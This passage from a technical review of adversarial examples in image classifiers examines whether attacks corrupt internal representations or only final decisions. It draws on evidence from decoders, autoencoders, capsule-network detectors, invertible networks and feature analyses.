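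Allakhverdov and colleagues also ran a control that decoding experiments on attacked images have lacked. They computed a single matrix $Q$ from 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, so that $Q$ turns the tokens of a photograph into those of its copy. They then applied $Q$ to the tokens of new photographs and decoded the result. The decoded pictures had red and blue swapped and were almost identical to reconstructions of real colour-swapped photographs. The decoder was not trained on tokens altered by $Q$, so at least for this change its output reflects the representation rather than defaulting to a familiar picture.

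The decoder first rescales every token to length 1, keeping only its direction, because some encoders produce a few extremely long tokens. The reconstruction would therefore not show any change an attack made to the tokens' lengths.

Representation autoencoders are another source of decoders. They pair a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 with a trained decoder, so that an image generator can work on representations and leave the pixels to the decoder. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, get much sharper reconstructions by decoding the sum of the last $K$ layers of an encoder with $L$ layers:

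$$h=\sum_{\ell=L-K+1}^{L} z_\ell .$$

Their reconstruction examples use DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, with $K=23$, which suits image quality but is a poor choice for examining attacks. In CaffeNet, an attack on the label changed the late layers much more than the early ones. If damage also builds up with depth in DINOv3, summing 23 layers mixes the damaged ones with many that still describe the original image, and the reconstruction will look better than the final layer alone would justify. A decoder with $K=1$ avoids this problem.

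The experiments in these works cover ordinary photographs, edited tokens and image generation. No one seems to have repeated the dog experiment on SigLIP2, DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a many-step attack, although Pulfer and colleagues have published their attack code and Allakhverdov and colleagues have published their decoders.

The choice of attack would largely determine what such a repeat could reveal. A feature adversary that exactly matched the tokens of a lion photograph would make every decoder reconstruct the lion. An attack that instead pushes the tokens as far as possible from their original values may move them to a region where the decoder has no training examples, and Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that the decoder can then produce implausible pictures. An attack on the classification head does not determine how the rest of the token grid changes, so the reconstruction could show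 a dog, a lion or neither.

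## Networks that contain their own decoder

Some networks include a decoder that turns their representations back into images, so researchers don't have to train one separately. Autoencoders and capsule networks learn their decoders from ordinary images, so these decoders can still fail on unfamiliar representations. An invertible network has an exact decoder, which always recovers the input image. This creates a problem for the method of judging a representation by what it decodes to.

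### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from $z$. The two learn together, without labels, to make the output resemble the input. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder returns a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. Training maximises

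$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, to keep the codes of all images close to one fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to alter an image slightly so that the autoencoder would reconstruct a different one. They searched for a perturbation $d$ that solves

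$$\min_d\ \Delta(z_a,z_t)+C\|d\|\quad\text{such that}\quad L\le x+d\le U ,$$

where $z_a$ is the code of the altered image, $z_t$ the code of the target image, and $L$ and $U$ are the limits of valid pixel values. $\Delta$ measures the mismatch between the codes, and $C$ sets the price of a larger perturbation. The result is a feature adversary for the latent code. An earlier attempt to push the output itself towards the target had only blurred the reconstruction.

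Tabacof and colleagues ran the attack on 25 random pairs of original and target images, with 100 values of $C$ for each pair, on both MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. As the perturbation grew, the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion, until the codes of the altered image and the target were practically equal. By tuning $C$ by hand, they could find altered images that still resembled the original but whose reconstructions resembled the target. Usually, though, a convincing reconstruction of the target required heavy distortion of the input.

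Classifiers seemed to behave differently at first. The probability of the wrong class stayed near zero and then jumped. When Tabacof and colleagues plotted logits instead of probabilities, the jump disappeared and the change was again proportional to the perturbation. With two classes and a difference $m$ between their logits, the probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

If a growing perturbation moves $m$ evenly from −5 to 5, $p$ rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and three quarters of that rise happens between $m = -2$ and $m = 2$. The label can therefore change suddenly while the representation changes gradually.

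Their conclusion that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers is true of the attacks they compared, but the attack on the autoencoder has to replace the whole picture, while the attack on the classifier only has to change the label. Suppose a classifier reads the latent code and labels the target image correctly. Any perturbation that moves the code all the way to the target's code also changes the classifier's label. So changing the label never requires a larger perturbation than replacing the whole picture, and it will usually require a much smaller one.

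### A wrong label and a wrong picture from the same code

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked a classifier and a decoder that shared one encoder. Their main network was a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder is also trained to fool a discriminator. They froze this network and trained a classifier on its latent codes. The classifier reached 98.05% accuracy on MNIST. They then attacked it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation size and the loss for a chosen wrong label.

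The attack made the classifier give every altered image the chosen wrong label, reducing its accuracy to 0%. However, the decoder's reconstructions often did not match that label. When the chosen label was 0, many reconstructions did not show a zero. When it was 4, they consistently failed to show a recognisable 4. Most looked like a 5, but those made from altered images of fives looked like a 0 or a 3.

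This is one of the few direct observations of a reconstruction that matches neither the original object nor the new label. Kos and colleagues' explanation is that the classifier sometimes gives confident labels to codes far from those of the training images, and the decoder cannot turn such codes into plausible pictures. If they are right, the attack changed the representation a great deal but did not turn it into one of the other class.

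Two further attacks targeted the reconstructed picture. The latent attack brought the input's code close to a target's code, as in Tabacof and colleagues' experiment, and the output attack brought its reconstruction close to the target's reconstruction. On MNIST, almost every image from the latent attack decoded to the intended zero. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 did so convincingly, compared with about 5 of 100 for the output attack. On CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, both attacks worked, and the output attack did slightly better. Tabacof and colleagues' failure to attack the output therefore seems to depend on the data and the details of the search.

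The perturbations were fairly large. The latent attack's root-mean-square change per pixel value was 0.105 on MNIST, 0.051 on SVHN and 0.088 on CelebA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 27, 13 and 22 grey levels, whereas an attack with an $\epsilon$ of 8 cannot average more than 8. Kos and colleagues say that two of the twelve altered house numbers shown in the paper look like zeros themselves, and two more can be read either way. But size alone doesn't explain the changed reconstructions, because random noise of the same size had no significant effect on MNIST reconstructions. The classifier attack also changed MNIST pixels slightly more than the latent attack did (0.120 against 0.105), so its failure to produce zeros came from the direction in which it moved the code.

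Kos and colleagues also decoded the attacked image's code, encoded the reconstruction and classified the new code, a check that most decoding experiments omit. This improved the classifier's accuracy under attack by 60% on average. Decoding and re-encoding thus often removed whatever had caused the wrong label, even though the decoder had only the attacked code to work from.

### Capsule networks that check their own reconstruction

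A capsule network replaces single units with small groups of units, called capsules, that each output a vector. The last layer has one capsule for each class. The length of a capsule's vector indicates how strongly the network detects that class, and its direction describes attributes such as the object's pose. The network predicts the class with the longest vector. A small decoder then reconstructs the input from that vector, with the vectors of all other classes set to zero.

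Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, proposed using this reconstruction to check that "the network is perceiving what we expect it to perceive". If an image that the network labels 1 does not look like the reconstruction from the capsule for 1, something is probably wrong with the image. In their first example, FGSM made the network label a 6 and a 9 as 1, and both reconstructions looked more like a 1 than the inputs did. In another set of FGSM examples, no capsule produced a reconstruction that looked sensible for any class.

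The reconstructed 1 is weaker evidence of a changed representation than the lion that Bordes and colleagues decoded. This decoder receives numbers only in the positions for the winning class, so its input identifies that class. In training, the positions for 1 held numbers only when the image really was a 1, so the decoder may have learned to draw something like a 1 whatever those numbers are.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, developed the check into a detector. It flags an image $x$ as adversarial if

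$$\|r(v_{f(x)})-x\|_2>\theta ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $v_{f(x)}$ the vector of its capsule and $r$ the decoder. They set $\theta$ so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images. For comparison they gave a conventional convolutional network, with the same number of parameters, a decoder that uses its whole last hidden layer.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to satisfy it. The reconstructive attack, R-PGD, alternates between two steps. In its untargeted form, these are

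$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta+c\,\beta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)\big),$$

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta-c\,(1-\beta)\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta\|r(v_{f(x+\delta)})-(x+\delta)\|_2\big).$$

The first step moves the image away from its true label $y$. The second makes the image more like the reconstruction from the class the network now predicts. The constant $c$ is the step size, $\beta$ sets the balance between the two steps, and clipping keeps every pixel change within $\epsilon$. The targeted form instead raises the probability of a chosen class.

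In the table, the first number of each pair is the percentage of images that the network gave the attacker's chosen label, and the second is the percentage that also escaped detection. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. For MNIST, $\epsilon$ was 0.3 (about 77 grey levels), and for the other datasets it was 0.1 (about 26).

| Images | Capsules, PGD | Capsules, R-PGD | Convolutional, PGD | Convolutional, R-PGD |
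|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86 / 0 | 50.7 / 33.7 | 100 / 0 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55 / 10 | 53.7 / 29.8 | 98 / 19 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
| SVHN | 84 / 46 | 82.0 / 79.2 | 100 / 86 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

The detector caught every successful PGD attack on MNIST, but on SVHN it missed more than half of the successful attacks on the capsule network. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the use of squared pixel distance, which is a poor measure of visual similarity for colour photographs. They also conclude that attacks succeed much less often when they must keep the reconstruction close to the input. For the capsule network, this holds only on MNIST, where the success rate falls from 86% to 50.7%. On the other two datasets, it falls by at most two percentage points.

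### Attacks that turn into pictures of the other class

The decoder adds a constraint that an ordinary attack doesn't have. To get the capsule network to label a 5 as 0 without setting off the detector, an attacker must keep the altered image close to something the decoder can produce from the capsule for 0. Since the decoder has learned to produce zeros from that capsule, the easiest way to satisfy both conditions may be to make the image look like a zero.

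In a random sample of undetected R-PGD images from SVHN with target 0, many of those made against the capsule network looked like zeros, but few of those made against the convolutional networks did. An image that people also take for a zero is no longer an adversarial example, because the label 0 is then correct. The choice of target mattered too. Qin and colleagues show that on Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network could turn ankle boots into few classes other than sandals and sneakers, but could turn shirts into T-shirts, pullovers, dresses and coats.

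The same group measured this in a follow-up paper, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020). They showed images of house numbers to paid online workers, with $\epsilon$ limited to 16 grey levels and five people labelling each image. People gave the attacker's label to 69.7% of the images that had fooled the capsule network and escaped detection, compared with 14.3% for a conventional network with a similar architecture. Both figures are for black-box attacks, which the researchers computed on one network and then applied to another.

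The 69.7% figure applies to a selected group of images. Only 28.7% of black-box PGD attacks and 37.0% of the detector-aware attacks changed the label as intended, and some of those set off the detector. The percentages also count only images on which the people agreed. On CIFAR-10, the altered images became harder to recognise but did not reliably resemble the target class.

For attacks that the detector does catch, the follow-up reports how the network classifies its own reconstructions. The network was trained with an additional loss that encourages it to give a reconstruction the same label as the input. In one example, PGD made the network label a picture of a 4 as a 3. The network reconstructed the picture from the capsule for 3, then classified the reconstruction as a 4. The researchers report that such mismatches are common enough to make this test their most effective single detector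 of PGD at a low rate of false alarms. Without the additional loss, the test would wrongly flag 33.46% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a changed label is weak evidence of an attack in a network trained without that loss.

The reconstruction may show a 4 because the capsule for the wrong class still encodes the original digit, or because the background capsules do. In this version of the network, the decoder always receives the background capsules. On SVHN the last layer has 25 capsules of four numbers each, ten for the digits and 15 for the background, so the decoder gets 60 numbers from the background and only four from the winning class. If the shape of the 4 came from those 60 numbers, the network has kept the original digit in a part of the representation that does not determine the label.

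Capsules alone do not make attacks visible. In *CapsAttacks* (2019), Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues misled capsule networks on German traffic signs with perturbations that people could not notice. Attacked images came to resemble the target class mainly when the attacker also had to pass the reconstruction check. Qin and colleagues doubt that the check would carry over directly to ImageNet, where a capsule for one class would also have to reconstruct everything else in the photograph.

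### What follows from an exact inverse

An invertible network discards nothing. One common building block splits the activations into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$a'=a,\qquad b'=b+g(a),$$

where $g$ can be any network. Since $a'$ still contains $a$, subtracting $g(a')$ from $b'$ recovers $b$ exactly. A stack of such blocks, $F$, turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and running the blocks backwards returns the image. For an adversarial example $x+\delta$ this means

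$$F^{-1}(F(x+\delta))=x+\delta .$$

An invertible network's code for the altered panda image decodes to exactly that image, whatever the attack did to the activations. The same holds for every adversarial example and every invertible network, including one with random weights that has learned nothing about pandas. A reconstruction that shows a panda therefore does not show that only the network's final decision was wrong.

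Therefore, if perceiving means more than receiving the input, a network does not perceive something just because someone can decode it from the network's representation. The network may not use everything it encodes, so we also have to ask which part of the representation its label depends on.

The argument also applies, by degrees, to networks that discard information. The less a layer has discarded, the less surprising it is that the original object reappears. Ganeshan and colleagues recovered the clean object after PGD from Mixed_7b, a layer with 131,072 numbers. A picture recovered from that many numbers is weaker evidence about the basis of the label than one recovered from 2,048 would be. Recovery was not guaranteed, however, because their FDA attack did remove the object from the same layer.

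### Combining the logits of one image with the rest of another

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used an invertible network to separate the part of the code that determines the label from everything else. The first 1,000 numbers in the final code of their fully invertible RevNet, $z_s$, are the ImageNet logits, so the network has no separate head. The label does not depend on the remaining numbers, $z_n$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $z_n$ would contain 149,528 of the 150,528 numbers. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between ResNet-18's 30.4% and VGG-19's 28.7%, which made it a competent classifier for its time.

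They took the logits of one image and the remaining code of another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n).$$

The resulting picture looked like the image that had supplied $\tilde z_n$, but its logits, and therefore its probabilities for all 1,000 classes, were exactly those of the other image. Almost any visible content could be combined with almost any set of logits. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same on MNIST, and approximately the same on an ordinary ResNet-152, where they had to search for the images by gradient descent.

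Suppose an image is decoded from the logits of a gibbon photograph and the remaining code of a panda photograph. People see a panda but the network labels it "gibbon", as with an adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the network can be described either as reacting to a change in the panda photograph that does not matter, or as failing to react to a change in the gibbon photograph that does. They call the second kind of failure excessive invariance.

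For this image, the result of decoding depends entirely on which layer is decoded. The exact inverse of the full code returns the panda. A decoder that receives only the logits cannot distinguish the image from the gibbon photograph, because their logits are identical. If it works as Teterwak and colleagues' generator does on ordinary photographs, it will return something like a gibbon. Their faithful reconstructions are consistent with the claim that logits don't determine a picture's content. In ordinary photographs the logits are correlated with the rest of the code, so a decoder can learn to infer the rest from the logits, but the combined images break that correlation.

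The ignored part of the code also contains the class. A classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on $z_n$ alone was even more accurate than the network's own logits. They traced this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for putting enough information about the label into the logits but does not penalise it for leaving more elsewhere. Their alternative adds an opponent:

$$\min_\theta\max_\varphi\ \Big[-\sum_i y_i\log p_i(z_s)+\sum_i y_i\log q_i(z_n)\Big].$$

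Here $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$, computed from the logits, and $q_i$ is the opponent's probability for that class, computed from the ignored part $z_n$. The opponent, with weights $\varphi$, learns to predict the class from $z_n$, while the network, with weights $\theta$, learns to remove information about the class from $z_n$. After this training on MNIST, replacing $z_n$ changed a digit's style but no longer its identity.

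Another test shows that an invertible network may use little of the information it retains. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the digit. The network trained in the usual way made no errors on these images, but when they removed the pixel, its error rate rose to 57.1%, even though its code had always contained the digit's shape. With the new loss, the error rate was 34.7%, still far higher than a network could achieve using the shapes.

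Adversarial training does not fix this kind of failure. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that robust models are more vulnerable than standard ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the model's label. A robust model's stable representation can therefore be a defect if the object in the picture has changed.

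### Separating the parts of an attacked code

The images that Jacobsen and colleagues combined did not come from a standard attack. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, applied a similar exchange to FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Their network was an invertible residual network for CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 90%. Each of its blocks computes $y=x+g(x)$, where $g$ changes less than its input does. One can therefore recover $x$ by repeating

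$$x^{k+1}=y-g(x^k).$$

If $g(x)=x/2$ and $y=3$, starting from 3 gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, and the values close in on the correct answer, 2.

Bai and colleagues split the original image's code into logits $u$ and the remainder $w$, and the attacked image's code into logits $u'$ and the remainder $w'$. Decoding $u'$ with $w'$ necessarily returns the adversarial example, but decoding $u'$ with $w$, or $u$ with $w'$, produced pictures unlike any natural image. They concluded that attacks change both parts of the code and that the two changes depend on each other. This surprised them because an attack aims only to change the label.

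The first half of this conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, because almost any small change to the pixels, including random noise, will alter both parts of the code. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and 3,062 numbers in its code are not logits, so a perturbation could leave all of those numbers unchanged in only about ten directions. Bai and colleagues do not compare the attacks with noise of the same size. The failed exchanges are more informative because they show that the attack's change to the logits, which alone determine the label, does not by itself correspond to a small change in the picture.

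Bai and colleagues measured how far each attack moves the code just before the classification layer, and their results also show how much this distance depends on the attack. The last two rows are their own attacks, which start from the code and use the inverse to find the picture. The $w$ attack fixes logits that give a wrong label and then adjusts the rest to keep the change in the code small, while the $z$ attack adjusts both parts together.

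| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Euclidean distance in pixels | Euclidean distance in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.98% | 1.73 | 25.34 |
| PGD | 7.71% | 1.52 | 23.93 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.81% | 0.085 | 1.90 |
| $w$ attack | 0.00% | 9.57 | 0.059 |
| $z$ attack | 18.66% | 3.23 | 0.035 |

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack fool the network equally often, but PGD moves the code more than twelve times as far, so most of that movement is not needed to produce the wrong label. A large change in the code under PGD may therefore reflect how far the attack overshoots, and does not necessarily mean that the error requires a different representation.

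The $w$ attack moves the code about 400 times less than PGD does, yet changes the pixels six times as much. The pixel distances of the $z$ attack have a long tail, and some images from the $w$ attack, such as one of a frog, changed visibly. So in this network, two codes can be almost identical even when their pictures differ more than a photograph and its PGD copy do.

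## Evidence from activations and from the perturbations

Every reconstruction depends partly on the search or decoder that produced it. Researchers can avoid this dependence by comparing the activations of an attacked image directly with those of real photographs. The distances Bai and colleagues measured show only how far an attack moves a representation, so researchers also have to measure where it ends up to find out whether it now resembles another class.

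### Neurons that seem to detect objects

In the deep layers of an image classifier, many neurons (single units of the network) respond most strongly to one kind of object or part, such as the head of a bird. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether these neurons still respond to the object after an attack. The activations might still fit the object in the picture but not separate the classes well enough, which would be a decision error, or they might no longer fit the object.

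Dong and colleagues attacked each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs ten times, each time towards one of its ten least likely labels. For a photograph $x$ and a target label $t$, the attack looked for the image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x-x^*\|_2+\sum_{i=1}^{3}L_i(x^*,t),$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the losses of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The attack therefore had to fool three networks at once. It had no fixed $\epsilon$, only a price $\lambda$ on larger perturbations.

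For each neuron, researchers collected the 1% of real photographs and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most. One neuron in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responded most strongly to real photographs of bird heads. The attacked images that activated it most showed all sorts of objects, and the network had mislabelled most of them as birds. This group contained no attacked pictures of real birds.

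The same pattern held across neurons. The more specific a neuron's preferred classes were, the less they matched the true classes of its top attacked images and the more they matched the target classes. This supports the second possibility, but only for the strongest activations, because a neuron could still respond moderately to every real bird in the attacked set without any of those images reaching the top 1%.

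### Distances to the original and the target class

Dong and colleagues also measured where the whole representation ends up, using the last convolutional layer. Let $\phi$ be the representation at that layer, $y$ the original class and $t$ the target class, and let $\bar d$ be the average Euclidean distance between the members of two sets. Their two ratios are

$$r_1=\frac{\bar d\big(\phi(x^*),\{\phi(x)\}_y\big)}{\bar d\big(\{\phi(x)\}_y,\{\phi(x)\}_y\big)},\qquad r_2=\frac{\bar d\big(\phi(x^*),\{\phi(x)\}_t\big)}{\bar d\big(\{\phi(x)\}_y,\{\phi(x)\}_t\big)} .$$

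An unaltered photograph of the original class scores about 1 on both $r_1$ and $r_2$. An $r_1$ above 1 means the attacked image lies further from its original class than members of that class usually lie from each other. An $r_2$ below 1 means the attacked image lies closer to the target class than photographs of the original class usually do.

| Network | $r_1$, standard | $r_2$, standard | $r_1$, after adversarial training | $r_2$, after adversarial training |
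|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In the standard networks, the attack moves the representation away from the original class and towards the target. The ratios are easier to interpret than the cosine distances in *FDA* because they compare this movement with the usual distances between photographs.

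These ratios can also be compared with those expected for a real photograph of the target class. Its $r_1$ would be the typical distance between the two classes divided by the typical distance within the original class. If both classes are equally spread out, its $r_2$ would be the inverse of $r_1$. For ResNet-18, $r_1$ is 1.34 and its inverse is 0.75, almost exactly the measured $r_2$ of 0.76, so the averages are compatible with a complete move into the target class. AlexNet's $r_1$ is only 1.07, so its attacked images have hardly left the original class, although they have come closer to the target. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over many pairs of classes and Dong and colleagues don't give the distances between classes.

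Another measurement suggests that even in ResNet-18 the attacked images do not look like ordinary members of the target class. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the representations of each class's training photographs, then computed how probable each test image was under the distribution for its predicted class. In ResNet-18, a random attacked image was less typical of its predicted class than a random real one about 93% of the time. The figure was 85% for VGG-16 and 82% for AlexNet. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that attacks on the label in CaffeNet produced representations that did not fit those of nearby photographs.

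The figures after adversarial training are less informative than they look, because the training included a penalty on the distance between the representations of an image and its attacked copy. Smaller distances were therefore partly the aim. Dong and colleagues also reused the old test images, which they had computed against the standard networks.

### The deviation grows with depth

Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, ran attacked digits through VGG-16. At several convolutional layers, they found the clean training image whose representation was most similar to the attacked digit's and checked whether it belonged to the digit's true class. The table gives the percentage of correct matches on MNIST, with the whole network's accuracy in the last column.

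| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.53 | 98.91 | 98.20 | 96.75 | 99.52 |
| FGSM | 69.19 | 44.51 | 26.35 | 23.29 | 19.94 |
| PGD | – | 18.45 | 7.61 | 4.82 | 3.89 |

At layer 13, the last convolutional layer, the nearest neighbour is correct only slightly more often than the network's own label, so nearly all the errors are already visible in the representation before the fully connected layers process it. This is fairly direct evidence against a pure decision error, but the attack was large enough to see easily, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. Asadi and colleagues also do not compare it with random noise of the same size.

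They also tried to repair the representation by removing the correlations between the channels of layer 13, then giving the channels the means and correlations of a clean training image. Accuracy under PGD rose to 90.61%, but the result depended heavily on the choice of clean image. In one comparison, accuracy was 91.36% with the training image nearest in pixels and 19.64% with the one nearest in layer 13 itself, which usually shows the wrong digit. The clean image evidently supplied much of the information about the class, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the layer still contained the correct digit.

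### Why a reconstruction can still show the original object

Ganeshan and colleagues also attacked towards the least likely label, and VGG-16 is one of the networks in which they recovered the original object after PGD. Their reconstructions need not conflict with Dong and colleagues' ratios, because the ratios measure distance to a class, not how much information about the original image remains.

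Suppose that a photograph's representation is the average $\mu_y$ of its class plus a remainder $u$, which encodes the pose, the background and everything else that distinguishes this photograph from others of its class. An attack that adds $\mu_t-\mu_y$ changes

$$\mu_y+u\quad\text{to}\quad\mu_t+u .$$

The representation is now about as far from each class as a real photograph of the target class would be, yet $u$ has not changed. A search for an image that matches this representation still has a great deal of information about the original scene. It may be unable to match the added part with a smooth picture, and would then return something close to the original photograph and leave a mismatch. Real attacks may not separate this cleanly, but the example shows that both measurements can be correct.

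A representation can also contain evidence for both objects. Dong and colleagues removed single neurons and measured how much the prediction changed. When VGG-16 labelled an attacked picture of a bulbul, a songbird, as "moving van", the most influential neurons included some that respond to birds. The example comes from their discussion of adversarially trained networks, whose neurons responded to the true object more reliably, so it doesn't show that a standard VGG-16 would represent the bird as clearly.

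### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong labels

The activations show that the attack moves the representation towards the target class, but not whether the altered pixels contain any real evidence for that class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that they do. For them, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

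$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 .$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker may choose the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so the network learns both robust and non-robust features.

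To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a target label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible object has almost no relation to the label. With fixed targets, every image of one class receives the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would get every test image wrong. The second data set here is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

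| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network could only have learned what cats look like from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. With random targets, a small part of the accuracy may come from robust features, because the attack can weakly correlate them with the new label. With fixed targets, relying on robust features would lead to the wrong answer, so the 43.7% is more convincing even though it is lower.

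If this is right, the network labels the altered panda "gibbon" because it detects patterns in the pixels that people cannot see but that do predict gibbons in ordinary photographs. The mislabeling would then be hard to classify as either a decision error or a corrupted representation.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears on feature adversaries. They altered random training images so that each one's final representation matched that of a target image. With a standard network, the results still looked like the starting images. They gave each image its target's label and trained a new network on them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and their new network reached 81.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Sabour and colleagues could match representations even in an untrained network, but in a trained one the match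 evidently carries information about the target class that a different network can learn from.

Ilyas and colleagues also warn that if an explanation of a network enforces human expectations, it hides the network's non-robust features. A search with a natural-image penalty enforces such expectations, and a decoder that tends to produce ordinary-looking photographs may do so too.

### Adversarial examples without predictive patterns

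Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He constructed them with an attack that fools one network but not others of the same kind. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with the objective

$$\min_{x^*}\ L\big(f_0(x^*),t\big)+L\big(\tilde f(x^*),y\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the attacked network and $\tilde f$ the average output of several others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The first term pushes $f_0$ towards the target label, and the second keeps the others at the original label.

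The attack succeeded on the network it was aimed at. But networks trained on these images with the target labels reached only 11.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, which is about chance. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% with ordinary PGD images. Ilyas and colleagues accept Nakkiran's counterexamples and say that their own results don't exclude other causes.

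Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, and they estimated how common they are among ordinary PGD examples. They compared the average output of four retrained networks on the original and the altered image, and divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changes the retrained networks' output. For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1 was 64.3% at an $\epsilon$ of 1 grey level, 39.6% at 3, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. For a robust model, the share was still 36.6% at 8 grey levels and 3.5% at 32.

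At the perturbation sizes used in most of the decoding experiments, PGD on a standard network probably exploits patterns that other networks also use, at least on CIFAR-10. Very small perturbations more often exploit a weakness specific to one network. These network-specific errors are also less stable under random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. After such changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the target label, but 85.7% of the deliberately non-transferable ones returned to the original label.

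The weakness behind an adversarial bug can lie in any layer, so such a bug is not necessarily a decision error. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on DINOv2 ruined the encoder's output, but it lost most of its effect after they retrained all of the encoder's weights. This looks like a bug, in Crawford and colleagues' sense, within the representation.

Dong and colleagues' ratios come from an attack that had to fool three different architectures at once, which favours patterns that all three use. An attack on a single network with a small $\epsilon$ might move the representation less clearly towards real photographs of the target class.

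### Recognisable shapes in the perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, dispute this. They suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes hidden by noise, and that each network's perturbation contains only fragments of these shapes. If so, averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the fragments.

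For each of 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, one study computed perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged all 2,700. After untargeted attacks, the average looked like a negative of the original object. Twelve people viewed each group of 50 averaged perturbations and chose the class of each object from the list of 20. After the highest and lowest scores in each group were excluded, their accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, recognised up to 56% of the averaged perturbations but only about 5% of those from a single network.

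Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, report the same recognition rates, so the two papers are not independent confirmation. The later paper also tests which part of the perturbation matters. Applying a perturbation of about 5 grey levels only to the object reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Applying the perturbation only to the background reduced accuracy less, to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was larger.

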